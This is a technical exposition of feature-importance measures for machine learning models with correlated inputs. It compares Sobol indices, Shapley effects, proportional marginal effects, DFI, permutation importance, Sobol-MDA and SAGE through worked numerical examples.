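The step-by-step construction of the functional ANOVA shows why. It gives

f_1 = 1.9x1

f_2 = 1.9x2

f_12 = x1 + x2 − 1.9x1 − 1.9x2 = −0.9(x1 + x2)

An interaction term appears even though the model only adds its features. Both one-feature terms include what x1 and x2 have in common, and f_12 subtracts the excess. The variances of the three terms are 3.61, 3.61 and 3.08, which add up to 10.30. The variance of the model's output is only 3.8 because the terms are now correlated, and their covariances contribute −6.50.

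Variance components therefore can no longer be interpreted as variances. Recovering the component of {1,2} from the lower indices gives 3.8 − 3.61 − 3.61 = −3.42, and a variance cannot be negative. Covariances between terms cause the negative value, as they did in the California housing results of Fumagalli and colleagues.

### The loss from deleting a feature

The identity T_u + L_−u = σ² still holds because it comes from the law of total variance, which does not require independence. In the example, the total index of x1 and the lower index of x2 add up to 0.19 + 3.61 = 3.8.

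The indices can still be interpreted as prediction errors for the same reason. Hart and Gremaud derived their approximation-error reading of the total index for dependent features as well. The best prediction of f without x1 is 1.9x2, and its error is 5% of the variance. The small total index is therefore correct, but only as a measure of how much accuracy one would lose by deleting x1 and keeping x2. Cho and Joseph call this a conditional deletion loss. If the correlation were exactly 1, this loss would be 0 for both features, because each would make the other unnecessary.

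When features are correlated, an analyst can't safely drop several of them just because each has a tiny total index, as they could with independent features. In this example, the two indices sum to 10% of the variance, but dropping both features loses 100% of it. The analyst has to compute the index of the whole group, or drop one feature at a time and recalculate the indices after each removal.

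Correlation between features can also change the index of a feature that is independent of them. In the running model, f = x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, giving x1 and x2 a correlation of 0.9 while keeping x3 independent of both raises the variance from 5 to 11.03. The total indices of x1 and x2 fall from 3 to 0.57, and that of x3 rises from 2 to 5.42, so x3 moves from last place to first. The index of x3 rises because the model multiplies x3 by 1 + x1x2, and the mean of x1x2 increases from 0 to 0.9.

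### Marginal and conditional filling-in

Each of these measures averages the output over the features outside some set, so computing it requires values for those features. Conditional filling-in draws the values given the features in the set, as in all the calculations above, while marginal filling-in draws them regardless of the features in the set. The two methods give the same results when the features are independent.

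With marginal filling-in, the average of x1 + x2 at a fixed x1 is x1, which has variance 1. The table shows the effect on each measure. The last column shows the results when the joint distribution itself is replaced with one in which x1 and x2 keep their own distributions but are independent.

| For f = x1 + x2 | Conditional | Marginal | Features made independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output variance | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2 |
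| Lower index of x1 | 3.61 | 1 | 1 |
| Total index of x1 (σ² minus the lower index of x2) | 0.19 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Superset measure of {1,2} (σ² minus both lower indices) | −3.42 | 1.8 | 0 |

The model has no interaction, but the superset measure is zero only in the last column. The conditional value is negative because the features duplicate each other. The marginal value is positive because the covariance between x1 and x2 adds 1.8 to the output variance, and neither feature produces that amount alone. Making the features independent restores every theorem from the earlier sections, but the indices then divide up a variance of 2, which is not the output variance in the real population, where the features are correlated.

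Marginal measures also depend on which formula one uses. Jansen's formula agrees with the formula in the table when the features are independent, but here, if one redraws x1 independently of x2, it gives a total index of 1 instead of 2.8. The squared formula for the superset measure gives 0 for an additive model, however the inputs are distributed.

The main objection to marginal filling-in is that it creates unlikely or impossible inputs. Mase and colleagues point out that mixing rows of a data set can produce records of people who finished high school before they were born, or of patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic. In the two-feature example, x1 and x2 are more than 1.34 apart in only 0.3% of real inputs but in about a third of the hybrid inputs. A trained model's output for such inputs may be arbitrary, or even designed to mislead. Mase and colleagues cite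 work from 2020 in which an algorithm that was unfair on real cases passed as fair, because two popular explanation methods relied on its output for artificial ones.

If x2 is an exact copy of x1, the models f = x1 and g = x2 give the same output for every input that can occur. Conditional measures depend only on those outputs, so they assign each feature the same importance in both models. Marginal measures give all the importance to x1 in f and to x2 in g. This distinction is right for someone who wants to know which column the code reads, but it doesn't correspond to any difference in the population.

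In practice, conditional filling-in requires estimating how each feature depends on the others. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) describes a shortcut for single features, which is to predict x_j from the other features by regression and add a prediction error taken from a random row. This is valid if the errors have the same distribution whatever the values of the other features. In the example, the new x1 would be 0.9x2 plus an error with variance 0.19, and Jansen's formula would give the conditional total index of 0.19.

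### Hooker's generalised decomposition

In 2007 Giles Hooker, building on Stone's earlier work, proposed changing the functional ANOVA itself. Instead of requiring all terms to be uncorrelated with one another, he required each term to be uncorrelated only with every function of fewer of its own features. For example, the term for {1,2} must be uncorrelated with any function of x1 alone or x2 alone, but f_1 and f_2 may be correlated. For f = x1 + x2, the terms are then x1, x2 and 0, so the spurious interaction disappears.

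When the features in f = x1x2 are independent, all of the variance comes from their interaction. At a correlation of 0.9, x1 and x2 are nearly equal, so the product is close to the square of either one. Hooker's conditions then give main effects of about 0.497(x1² − 1) and 0.497(x2² − 1), which together account for 98.9% of the variance. The interaction accounts for only the remaining 1.1%, so the model is almost additive over this population even though its formula is a product.

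*Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* (2013) gives a method for computing such terms from data. For each feature set, the method starts with products of one-feature functions. It then adds multiples of the functions already built for smaller sets, solving a system of linear equations to find the multiples that make the results uncorrelated with those functions.

Because f_1 and f_2 remain correlated, one still has to decide who gets their covariance. The usual index is the covariance of a term with the whole output. For x1 + x2 this gives each feature 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, half of the variance. But consider

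f = x1 − 0.5x2

The output variance is 0.35, and the index of x2 is 0.25 − 0.45 = −0.20, or −57% of the variance, even though deleting x2 would lose 14% of the variance. Owen and Prieur regard negative importance as one of two conceptual problems with this approach. The other is that the decomposition fails for inputs confined to a simplex, such as the proportions of ingredients in a mixture, which must add up to 1.

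### Cohort Shapley

Mase and colleagues conclude that importance measures should use only observed inputs. Their method, cohort Shapley, explains a single prediction by comparing rows of the data set. For a target row and a feature set u, it keeps the rows similar to the target on every feature in u and averages their predictions. Adding features to u narrows this cohort from the whole data set to rows that closely resemble the target. The Shapley value then divides the resulting change in the average among the features.

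One of their examples has three binary features and the model f = x1 − 2x2, which does not use x3. The combination (1,1,0) is impossible and the other seven are equally common. The average prediction is −3/7 and the prediction for the target (0,0,0) is 0, so the features' shares must add up to 3/7. Keeping only the rows with x3 = 0 raises the average from −3/7 to −1/3, because x3 gives some information about the other two features. The shares are about −0.55 for x1, 0.95 for x2 and 0.03 for x3. If the eighth combination were possible and equally common, x3's share would be 0.

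When rows match exactly, the cohort average is the conditional average of the output over the data. Its variance across all targets is therefore the lower index for the observed population, so cohort Shapley is the single-prediction counterpart of conditional filling-in. The method uses only the predictions, not the model, so outsiders can study a proprietary algorithm. But the user has to define "similar" for continuous features, and the computation needed for exact values grows exponentially with the number of features. With many features, the final cohort may contain only the target row.

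### Shapley effects and the unused feature

Shapley effects seem to avoid most of these difficulties. Owen and Prieur recommend them for dependent inputs because they exist for any function with finite variance, including functions on a simplex, and are never negative. For x1 + x2, each feature gets 1.9. For x1 − 0.5x2, the features get 70% and 30% of the variance, compared with 157% and −57% under the generalised decomposition.

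Now let the model ignore x2 completely:

f = x1

At a correlation of 0.9, x1 explains all of the variance, which is 1, and x2 alone explains 0.81 of it. x2 therefore gains 0.81 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second. The average is 0.405, so x2 gets about two fifths of the credit even though the model never uses it. In general, its share is half the squared correlation. Researchers in sensitivity analysis call this credit for an unused feature "Shapley's joke". Cho and Joseph note that if a model has p features that are all perfectly correlated, each gets 1/p, so the share of the one that matters shrinks towards zero as p grows.

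Reyero Lobo and colleagues consider this disqualifying for scientific work, because researchers who treat a positive score as a discovery will make false discoveries. They propose a minimal requirement for any importance measure: a feature should score zero exactly when it adds no information about the outcome to what the other features provide. Mase and colleagues instead want a measure that can give credit to unused variables, since an algorithm that isn't given a person's race may still use features associated with it.

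The two camps disagree about what the score is for. In the population, x2 alone can predict 81% of the variance in f, which a score of zero would not reflect. But deleting x2 changes nothing. The Shapley effect of 0.405 averages over both situations without describing either one.

Marginal filling-in is the simplest way to remove the credit. When only x2 is known, the marginal average of f = x1 is constant, so x2 explains nothing in any order and gets 0. But for f = x1 − 0.5x2, the same calculation gives x1 a share of 0.55 and x2 a share of −0.20, which are their indices in the generalised decomposition. Marginal filling-in therefore brings back both negative importance and impossible inputs.

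### Proportional marginal effects

Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, keep conditional filling-in and change how the variance is shared out. Where the Shapley value splits a surplus equally, their proportional marginal effects (PME) split it in proportion to what each feature's deletion would cost. With two features, the formula is

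PME_j = σ² · T_j / (T_1 + T_2)

At a correlation of 0.9, the total indices of x1 and x2 are 0.19 and 0 for f = x1, so x1 receives all of the importance. For f = x1 + 0.5x2, they are 0.19 and 0.0475, or shares of 80% and 20%. These shares are the same at any correlation strictly between −1 and 1, because correlation reduces both total indices by the same factor. The Shapley effects for this second function would be 53% and 47% at a correlation of 0.9.

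With more features, the Shapley value and PME can both be described by deleting features one at a time and recording the total loss after each deletion. In each order of deletion, a feature is assigned the increase in loss when it is removed. The Shapley value averages these increases equally over all orders. PME gives each order a weight proportional to 1 divided by the product of its successive total losses, so orders that begin with dispensable features count for more. Deleting an unused feature first causes no loss, so orders that begin with it receive all the weight, and the increase assigned to it in those orders is zero. Herin and colleagues prove that every unused feature gets exactly zero and every other feature gets a positive share, provided that no feature is an exact function of the others.

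PME differ from Shapley effects even for independent features. In the running model, the losses are 2, 4 and 5 in the two orders that begin with x3, and 3, 4 and 5 in the other four. PME give each of the first two orders a weight of 3/14 and each of the other four 1/7, while Shapley effects weight all six equally, at 1/6. The PME are 1.79 each for x1 and x2 and 1.43 for x3, while the Shapley effects are 1.83 each for x1 and x2 and 1.33 for x3.

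The proportional rule also gives little importance to features that a model barely uses. Cho and Joseph consider x1 + x2 + 0.001x3, where x3 has a correlation of 0.9 with x1 and x2 is independent of both. The Shapley effect of x3 is 20% of the variance, while its PME is 0.00005%. Removing unused features before computing Shapley effects would not remove x3, because the model does use it slightly.

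Herin and colleagues also compared the two measures on 2,000 simulated positions of a robot arm with four segments, whose lengths and angles were strongly correlated. The length of the first segment ranked first under both measures, with a Shapley effect of 35% and a PME of 48%. The length of the second segment, which had a correlation of 0.67 with the first, had a Shapley effect of 18% and a PME of 12%. For the second angle, the values were 10% and 15%. Herin and colleagues value this sharper ranking, but no correct ranking exists to check it against, and they describe their own tests as limited.

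### PRIME

PME are hard to estimate from real data. They need the total indices of all 2^d feature sets, and noise in the outcome makes even a useless feature look as if deleting it costs something. Cho and Joseph's PRIME (proportional inclusive marginal effects) addresses both problems in two stages:

1. Select features. Starting from a set chosen by linear regression, add the feature that most reduces the estimated prediction error, as long as the gain exceeds a margin for chance. Then remove features whose deletion costs no more than such a margin.
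2. Compute PME for the selected features only, after subtracting the estimated noise, and give every other feature zero.

Keeping a few unused features in the first stage does no harm in principle, because their PME are zero, but omitting a useful feature does. PRIME also replaces the nearest-neighbour estimate of prediction error, which averages the outcomes of neighbouring rows and therefore treats a slope in the regression function as noise. PRIME instead fits a small linear regression around each row.

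Cho and Joseph tested the method on a standard function with five relevant features, each paired with an irrelevant one that closely tracked it. The table shows the average error over 30 data sets, measured as half the sum of the absolute errors relative to the total importance.

| Rows | Correlation parameter within pairs | PRIME | PRIME without selection | PME from nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
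| 100 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.644 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.103 | 0.134 | 0.748 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.080 | 0.741 |
| 500 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.058 | 0.843 |

Most of the improvement remains without selection, so it seems to come mainly from the better estimates of prediction error. Selection reduces the error further and saves a lot of computation. With 100 rows and a correlation parameter of 0.9, it cut the median number of feature sets to evaluate from 1,024 to 32.

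Real data have no known true values to compare against, so Cho and Joseph relied on engineering knowledge. They analysed 1,030 measurements of concrete strength, using as features the concrete's age, its ingredients other than water, and the ratio of water to binder. Engineers consider this ratio important for strength. PRIME ranked it and age as the top two features, while the nearest-neighbour version of PME usually gave the ratio little importance. Shapley effects computed after selection with FIRST also did well, although they ranked fly ash above cement, which Cho and Joseph find suspicious. PRIME does not yet handle classification.

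### The decorrelated index

Verdinelli and Wasserman object to a different property of the total index, namely that it shrinks when a feature is correlated with others, however strongly the model depends on it. They call this correlation distortion. Reyero Lobo and colleagues give the formula for one of their corrections, which divides the total index by the variance that x_j retains once the other features are given:

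decorrelated index of x_j = T_j / E[Var(x_j | x_−j)]

For f = x1 + x2, the index is 0.19/0.19 = 1 for each feature. For f = x1, it is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. In any linear model, it equals the feature's squared coefficient, whatever the correlations. The index is thus closer to a squared slope than to a share of variance, and its values across features have no fixed sum.

The division corrects only for correlation between x_j and the other features. In the running model with a correlation of 0.9 between x1 and x2, the index of x1 becomes 0.57/0.19 = 3, which is its total index under independence. The index of x3 remains 5.42, because the correlation that inflates it is between x1 and x2.

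When the correlation is very high, the formula divides one small number by another. At a correlation of 0.999, the denominator is about 0.002, so any error in estimating the total index grows about 500-fold. Verdinelli and Wasserman also considered measures that treat x_j as independent of the other features, but these need predictions where there are few data. Reyero Lobo and colleagues question whether a measure should correct for correlation at all. For example, the number of rooms in a house overlaps with its floor area, and someone interested in what each feature adds may want a measure that discounts the overlap.

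### Disentangled Feature Importance

Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, go further in the other direction and want correlated features to share credit. Their method, DFI, has three steps:

1. Transform the features into the same number of independent "latent" features, z1 to zd.
2. Compute the total index of each latent feature. Since these are independent, all the earlier theory applies to them.
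3. Pass the importance back. Each original feature receives a part of every latent feature's importance, weighted by the squared rate at which the original feature changes with the latent one.

An older proposal by Mara and Tarantola, which Hart and Gremaud mention, also makes the features independent first, by removing from each feature what the previous ones predict. The result depends on the order of the features. For x1 + x2, whichever feature comes first gets 95% of the variance. DFI instead uses optimal transport, which treats the features symmetrically and matches the data to independent normal variables while moving the points as little as possible.

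For normal features with a correlation of 0.9, the transformation gives x1 = 0.847z1 + 0.531z2 and x2 = 0.531z1 + 0.847z2. If f = x1, the latent features have total indices of 0.718 and 0.282. Passing these back gives

x1: 0.718 × 0.718 + 0.282 × 0.282 = 0.595

x2: 0.282 × 0.718 + 0.718 × 0.282 = 0.405

These are exactly the Shapley effects. The two measures coincide for every linear model of two standardised normal features, so DFI, like Shapley effects, gives credit to unused features. However, DFI does not require evaluating every feature set, and it comes with confidence intervals.

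In other cases the result depends on the transformation. As the correlation in this example approaches 1, the formula gives each feature half of the variance. For two exact copies, Du and colleagues use a single latent feature that both copies express, and each copy gets the whole variance. They state that DFI is a family of measures and recommend reporting the chosen settings.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues criticise DFI for meeting their minimal requirement only among the latent features. They argue that passing importance back inflates the scores of irrelevant features and can produce a high rate of false discoveries. The June 2026 version of the DFI paper largely accepts the premise, and says that a large score does not make a feature indispensable and that DFI is not a criterion for selecting features. Its intended use is closer to the paper's study of what makes HIV resistant to an antibody,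 which used 611 samples and 832 features in 14 groups. The highest scores went to several correlated groups that describe the site where the antibody binds and the sugars around it. A biologist may well want to see that whole cluster, while a measure of deletion loss could give each group in it a low score because the others can replace it.

### The same redundancy under six measures

The table shows the measures for two models, with a correlation of 0.9 between x1 and x2. The output variance is 1 for the first model and 2.15 for the second.

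| Measure | f = x1 | f = x1 + 0.5x2 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower index | 1 and 0.81 | 2.10 and 1.96 | How much of the output can this feature predict alone? |
| Total index | 0.19 and 0 | 0.19 and 0.05 | What is lost by deleting it and keeping the other? |
| Shapley effect | 0.595 and 0.405 | 1.15 and 1.00 | What does it add on average, if features arrive in random order? |
| PME | 1 and 0 | 1.72 and 0.43 | What is its share, if deletion losses set the proportions? |
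| Decorrelated index | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0.25 | How strongly does the output respond to it, with the other fixed? |
| DFI | 0.595 and 0.405 | 1.15 and 1.00 | How much of the underlying signal does it express? |

The differences between the measures grow as the correlation in the second model approaches 1. Both total indices go to 0, and the Shapley effects become equal. PME stay at 80% and 20%, and the decorrelated indices stay at 1 and 0.25. If x2 becomes an exact copy of x1, PME jump to an even split and the decorrelated index becomes 0/0. In that case x1 + 0.5x2 and 0.5x1 + x2 are equal for every possible input, so no measure based on possible inputs can show which feature has the larger coefficient. When the correlation is just below 1, PME and the decorrelated index still depend on which coefficient is larger, and an analyst has to estimate this from the few cases in which the two features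 differ.

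## Comparison with permutation, retraining and SAGE

Total indices and Shapley effects describe how a model's output varies. Several popular importance scores also use the real outcome y, and measure how much a model's error rises when it loses a feature. They differ in how they take the feature away:

- Permutation importance shuffles the feature's values across the rows of the data and leaves the model unchanged. Leo Breiman proposed it for random forests in 2001.
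- Conditional permutation importance replaces the feature's values with new draws given the other features.
- Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) retrains the model without the feature.
- SAGE averages features out of the predictions and uses the Shapley value to divide the model's accuracy among them.

### What moves the output and what lowers the error

Suppose that x1 and x2 are independent standard normal features and that the outcome is y = x1 + noise. A badly trained model predicts

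f = x1 + x2

The output has variance 2, and x2 accounts for half of it, so its total index is 1. Its permutation importance is 0 because shuffling x2 doesn't change the model's mean squared error. The error is noise − x2 before shuffling and noise − x2′ afterwards, where x2′ is the shuffled value.

Despite this zero, x2 makes the model less accurate. Replacing x2 with its mean would reduce the model to x1 and lower its mean squared error by 1. Shuffling does not detect this because it only replaces one irrelevant number with another.

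| Measure | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total index of f | 1 | 1 |
| Permutation importance | 2 | 0 |
| Rise in error when the feature is averaged out of f | 1 | −1 |
| Rise in error when the best model without the feature replaces f | 0 | −1 |

In the last row, x1 scores 0 even though it is the only useful feature. The model f predicts no better than a constant, which is also the best possible prediction without x1. In practice, LOCO compares two models from the same training procedure, so its result also depends on whether the procedure produces the same error in both models.

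For independent features and squared error, one formula covers the good and bad cases. Let m be the regression function, the true average of y given the features, and let m_u and f_u be the functional ANOVA terms of m and f. Shuffling x_j leaves the mean square of the output unchanged, so it affects the error only through the average product of outcome and output. It removes from that product every pair of terms that involves x_j. Hence

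permutation importance of x_j = 2 × (the sum of Cov(m_u, f_u) over all sets u that contain x_j)

A term of the model therefore counts only to the extent that it matches a term of the true function, and it counts negatively if it has the wrong sign. In the total index of f, every term counts by its own variance, whether or not it is correct. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) classes variance-based measures as explanations of a model because they use only its prediction function. Someone who wants to know what drives a lender's scores needs such a measure, even if the scores are inaccurate, but finding out what predicts default requires a measure that uses y.

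### When the two answers agree

If the model equals the regression function, the covariances in the formula become variances, and permutation importance is twice the total index. For the running model, f = x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, with y equal to f plus noise, the total indices are 3, 3 and 2, and the permutation importances are 6, 6 and 4.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove a broader equivalence, which also holds for correlated features. The proof relies on the fact that y − m(X) averages to zero whatever the features are, so it is uncorrelated with every function of them. For any predictor g, this gives

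E[(y − g)²] = E[(y − m)²] + E[(m − g)²]

The extra error of g is thus its mean squared distance from m. Different ways of removing x_j amount to different choices of g:

- **Retraining.** The best predictor without x_j is m_−j = E[y | x_−j]. Its distance from m is E[Var(m(X) | x_−j)], which is the total index T_j of the regression function.
- **Averaging out.** The conditional average of m(X) given x_−j is the same function m_−j. One can therefore get T_j without training a second model on y.
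- **Conditional permutation.** As in Jansen's formula, the original prediction and the one with a redrawn x_j have a mean squared difference of 2T_j, so the error rises by that amount.
- **Drop in R².** Dividing the retraining form by the variance of y gives the fall in the share of variance explained.

Averaging the predictions over K conditional redraws of x_j raises the error by (1 + 1/K)T_j, so multiplying the increase by K/(K + 1) gives T_j for any K. Permuting corresponds to K = 1, and averaging over the full conditional distribution corresponds to the limit as K grows.

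For x3 in the running model with noise of variance 1, the variance of y is 6 and the full model has an error of 1. The forms then give:

| Form | Calculation for x3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of m that remains once x1 and x2 are known | average of (1 + x1x2)² | 2 |
| Retraining, or averaging x3 out | 3 − 1 | 2 |
| Half the conditional permutation importance | (5 − 1)/2 | 2 |
| Variance of y times the drop in R² | 6 × (5/6 − 3/6) | 2 |

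Reyero Lobo and colleagues state the theorem starting from E[Var(y | x_−j)], which also contains the noise and would be 3 here. Their proof arrives at the correct version, which uses m(X).

### Shuffling correlated features

Ordinary permutation importance is missing from this list because it ignores the other features when it redraws x_j. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, worked out what it converges to as a random forest receives more and more data. (MDA stands for mean decrease accuracy, the usual name for permutation importance in that field.)

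Fix the other features x_−j. The original prediction uses an x_j from the conditional distribution, and the shuffled prediction uses one from the marginal distribution. The mean squared difference between independent draws from two distributions is the sum of their variances plus the squared difference of their means. Averaging over x_−j gives the limit

permutation importance = T_j + M_j + D_j

T_j is the ordinary total index. M_j is the total index x_j would have if it kept its own distribution but were independent of the other features. D_j measures how far shuffling shifts the average prediction at fixed x_−j. It is zero when the features are independent, and Bénard and colleagues find no clear interpretation for it when they are dependent.

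Take m = x1x2, where both features are standard normal with correlation ρ. For x1, the three parts are

T_1 = 1 − ρ²

M_1 = 1

D_1 = 3ρ²

At ρ = 0 the three terms add up to 2, twice the total index. At ρ = 0.9 they are 0.19, 1 and 2.43, which add up to 3.62. Permutation importance has almost doubled, while the loss from deleting x1 has fallen by four fifths. The third term, which has no clear meaning, now makes up two thirds of the score.

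When m is additive, T_j and D_j add up to M_j, so the limit is 2M_j. For x1 + x2, permutation importance is 2 for each feature, whatever their correlation. This may suit an analyst who wants to rank all the features the regression function uses, but it misleads one who wants a small set of predictors, because two nearly identical features both score highly.

The same data can also give different rankings in different software packages. Bénard and colleagues found three definitions of permutation importance in the main random-forest packages. `scikit-learn` shuffles a separate test set. `ranger` and `randomForest` use Breiman's definition, which computes each tree's error on the rows left out of its training. These two definitions have the limit above, although `randomForest` also rescales the result. `randomForestSRC` offers a third definition, which averages the trees' predictions before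 computing the error. Each tree has its own shuffle, so the averaging removes M_j and leaves T_j + D_j.

The extra parts can reverse a ranking. In one example from Bénard and colleagues, the outcome y depends on 1.5·x1x2 when x3 is positive and on x4x5 when x3 is negative. The correlation is 0.9 between x1 and x2 and 0.6 between x4 and x5. As shares of the variance of y, the total indices are 0.47 for x3, 0.10 each for x4 and x5, and 0.07 each for x1 and x2. Half the permutation importance is 0.64 for x1 and x2, 0.47 for x3, and 0.21 for x4 and x5, so permutation ranks x1 and x2 first even though removing either one loses the least explained variance.

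### Predictions where there are no data

These limits assume that training data eventually fill every region that shuffling reaches. Real data with correlated features leave such regions empty, so shuffling can create impossible inputs, as do other methods that draw features from their marginal distributions. Hooker and Mentch (2019) argue against shuffling for this reason in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, giving pregnant men as an example of an impossible input. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, a later version with Siyu Zhou as a third author, makes the same case.

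Hooker and Mentch tested how correlation affects permutation importance, using a linear outcome with ten features, where x1 to x5 had coefficients of 1 and x9 had a coefficient of 1.2. With independent features, random forests, neural networks and linear regression all ranked the features correctly. When x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9, forests and networks ranked both above x3, x4 and x5, and often above x9. Linear regression kept the correct order. In a linear model, permutation importance is twice the squared coefficient times the feature's variance, regardless of correlation, and the linear fit extrapolates sensibly into regions without data.

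A smaller experiment shows the mechanism. The outcome was x1 plus a little noise, x2 was irrelevant, and the two features had a correlation of 0.9. A forest trained on 200 rows predicted well along the diagonal, where the data lay. At a point with a large x1 and a small x2, some trees averaged outcomes from rows where both features were large, and others from rows where both were small. Predictions there changed with x2 although the outcome did not depend on it, so x2 appeared important. Neural networks failed in a different way, with predictions in the corners without data that varied widely between training runs.

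Hooker and Mentch recommend conditional permutation, or retraining the model after dropping or shuffling the feature. In their simulations, these alternatives ranked the features in the same order. On hourly bike-rental data, temperature looked important under the standard forest measure but quite unimportant when it was shuffled and the model retrained. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) propose three other replacements. One restricts permutation to the conditional distribution, another substitutes synthetic "knockoff" features, and the third changes a feature only over short ranges. They report that these designs reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

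### Removing a feature from a forest without retraining

Retraining avoids extrapolation, but with many features it is slow. Bénard and colleagues' Sobol-MDA estimates what a forest would lose without x_j by changing how the existing trees make predictions:

1. Send every row down the tree as usual. At a split on x_j, send it down both branches. The row then ends in several leaves.
2. Find the training rows that end in exactly the same set of leaves, and predict the average of their outcomes.
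3. Average over the trees, using for each row only the trees that did not train on it.
4. Subtract the original forest's error from the new error, and divide by the variance of y.

Suppose a tree splits first on x2, then splits the lower half at x1 = 0.3 and the upper half at x1 = 0.6. To remove x2, the method sends every row into both halves. Rows with x1 between 0.3 and 0.6 all reach the same two leaves, so their prediction becomes the average outcome of the training rows in that range, regardless of x2. In effect, this projects the original regions onto the x1 axis and divides it into three intervals.

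Bénard and colleagues prove that the result converges to T_j divided by the variance of y, for forests with slightly modified splitting rules. Each row passes through only a few splits in each tree, so the method has to recompute its prediction for only a few features. The total computing time does not grow with the number of features, whereas the time needed to retrain a forest once per feature grows with the square of that number.

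The hardest test had 200 features in five independent groups of 40, with a correlation of 0.8 within each group. The outcome was 2x1 + x41 + x81 + x121 + x161 plus noise, so one feature per group mattered. From 1,000 rows, the methods placed these five features on top with the following frequencies:

| Method | Runs with the five relevant features on top |
|---|---|
| Sobol-MDA | 90% |
| Permutation, error of the whole forest | 33% |
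| Permutation, error tree by tree | 0% |
| Retraining with data splitting | 0% |

The outcome is additive and the five relevant features are independent of each other, so every method in the table would find them with unlimited data, and the differences come from estimation. Permutation gave too much importance to features correlated with x1, the strongest feature. The retraining method, by Brian Williamson and colleagues, splits the data several times, which made its estimates too noisy to distinguish small effects from zero. The test is therefore evidence against this form of retraining with 1,000 rows, not against LOCO in general.

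On real data, Bénard and colleagues repeatedly removed the least important feature and retrained the forest. Choosing features with Sobol-MDA gave more accurate forests than the competing measures did on an HIV data set and an ozone data set, but made no significant difference on a prostate data set.

Later work has extended the idea beyond forests. In 2025, Reyero Lobo and colleagues described Sobol-CPI, which works with any model. It redraws x_j from its regression on the other features, averages the predictions over K redraws and applies the K/(K + 1) correction. If x_j is irrelevant, the method detects this as long as either the model or the redraw is correct. A correct model does not depend on x_j, so redrawing it leaves the predictions unchanged. A correct redraw preserves the joint distribution of features and outcome, so any model's error stays the same. In their experiments, conditional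 redrawing also gave steadier estimates than retraining did. Bénard and other colleagues have used projected forests to estimate Shapley effects, in a method called SHAFF.

### SAGE

Ian Covert, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020). They define importance as predictive power, and argue that earlier measures of predictive power do not account properly for interactions. In SAGE, the value of a feature group u is the reduction in error that it brings:

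v(u) = (error when predicting the mean) − (error when predicting with f averaged over the features outside u)

The SAGE value of a feature is its Shapley value in this game. If the loss is squared error, features are removed by conditional averaging, and the model equals m, then v(u) is the lower index L_u of the regression function, so the SAGE values are that function's Shapley effects.

SAGE values and Shapley effects differ for the faulty model f = x1 + x2 when the outcome is x1 + noise. In SAGE, the groups {1}, {2} and {1,2} have values of 1, −1 and 0, so x1 gets 1 and x2 gets −1. The Shapley effects of f are 1 and 1. The negative SAGE value shows that x2 is harmful, whereas permutation importance gives x2 a value of 0. Covert, Lundberg and Lee similarly report using SAGE to find corrupted features when a model performs unexpectedly badly.

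Permuting a feature and averaging it out also give different results in this example. Fumagalli and colleagues treat permutation importance as a feature's full effect on risk, which is the error added by removing the feature when all the others are present. They remove it by averaging it out, which gives −1 for x2. Shuffling x2 gives 0 because it replaces each value with a random one.

SAGE uses conditional averaging in theory, but the usual implementation fills in missing features from their marginal distribution. This is much easier, but it changes what SAGE measures. Conditional SAGE can assign importance to an unused feature, as Shapley effects do, whereas Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that marginal SAGE assigns zero to any feature that the regression function does not depend on. The names are therefore misleading, because the conditional version is the one that assigns importance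 for associations with y.

Neither version necessarily shows which features to keep. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites counterexamples in which the Shapley axioms hold but the values are unsuitable for choosing a subset of features.

### Classification and mutual information

Models that predict probabilities are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. For the best possible models, the LOCO importance of x_j under this loss is the conditional mutual information between y and x_j given the other features. This is the average amount that x_j reveals about y when the other features are already known. Conditional SAGE divides the mutual information between y and the whole set of features among the individual features.

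Let x1 and x2 be independent fair coin flips coded as 0 and 1, and let y be 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. The full model is always right and has a cross-entropy of 0. Without x1, the best prediction is a probability of one half, which has a cross-entropy of one bit. The conditional mutual information between x1 and y given x2 is therefore one bit, even though x1 and y are independent.

Permutation does not fit this scheme. After x1 is shuffled, the perfect model still makes every prediction with certainty, but half of them are wrong. When it is wrong, it gives the actual outcome a probability of 0, so its cross-entropy is infinite. Under squared error, the same example gives a total index of 1/4 and a permutation importance of 1/2, as the theorem requires. The factor of two between permuting and retraining is specific to squared error.

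### Testing for zero importance

An estimate from finite data is almost never exactly zero, so an analyst needs a test to decide whether a small value reflects a real effect. The usual normal approximation fails when the true index is zero, which is the null hypothesis of that test. In a linear model, the total index is the squared coefficient times the variance that x_j retains given the other features. If the true coefficient is 1, a small error in estimating it shifts its square by about twice that error, so the estimated index is roughly normal around its true value. If the true coefficient is 0, the estimated index is proportional to the squared error, so it cannot be negative, its distribution is far from normal, and it is much smaller than the standard formula implies. The same problem affects other models, because the total index is always a mean square.

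Reyero Lobo and colleagues review several remedies:

- Williamson and colleagues evaluate the full and the reduced model on separate parts of the data. The difference in error then keeps some random variation even when the feature is irrelevant, and the normal approximation works again. The price is a much larger variance and far fewer discoveries.
- One can compare the two models' losses row by row with a sign test or a Wilcoxon test, which limits false positives even in small samples.
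- Randomization tests compare the loss on the real x_j with the losses on many conditional redraws of it. They are valid if the redraws follow the correct conditional distribution.

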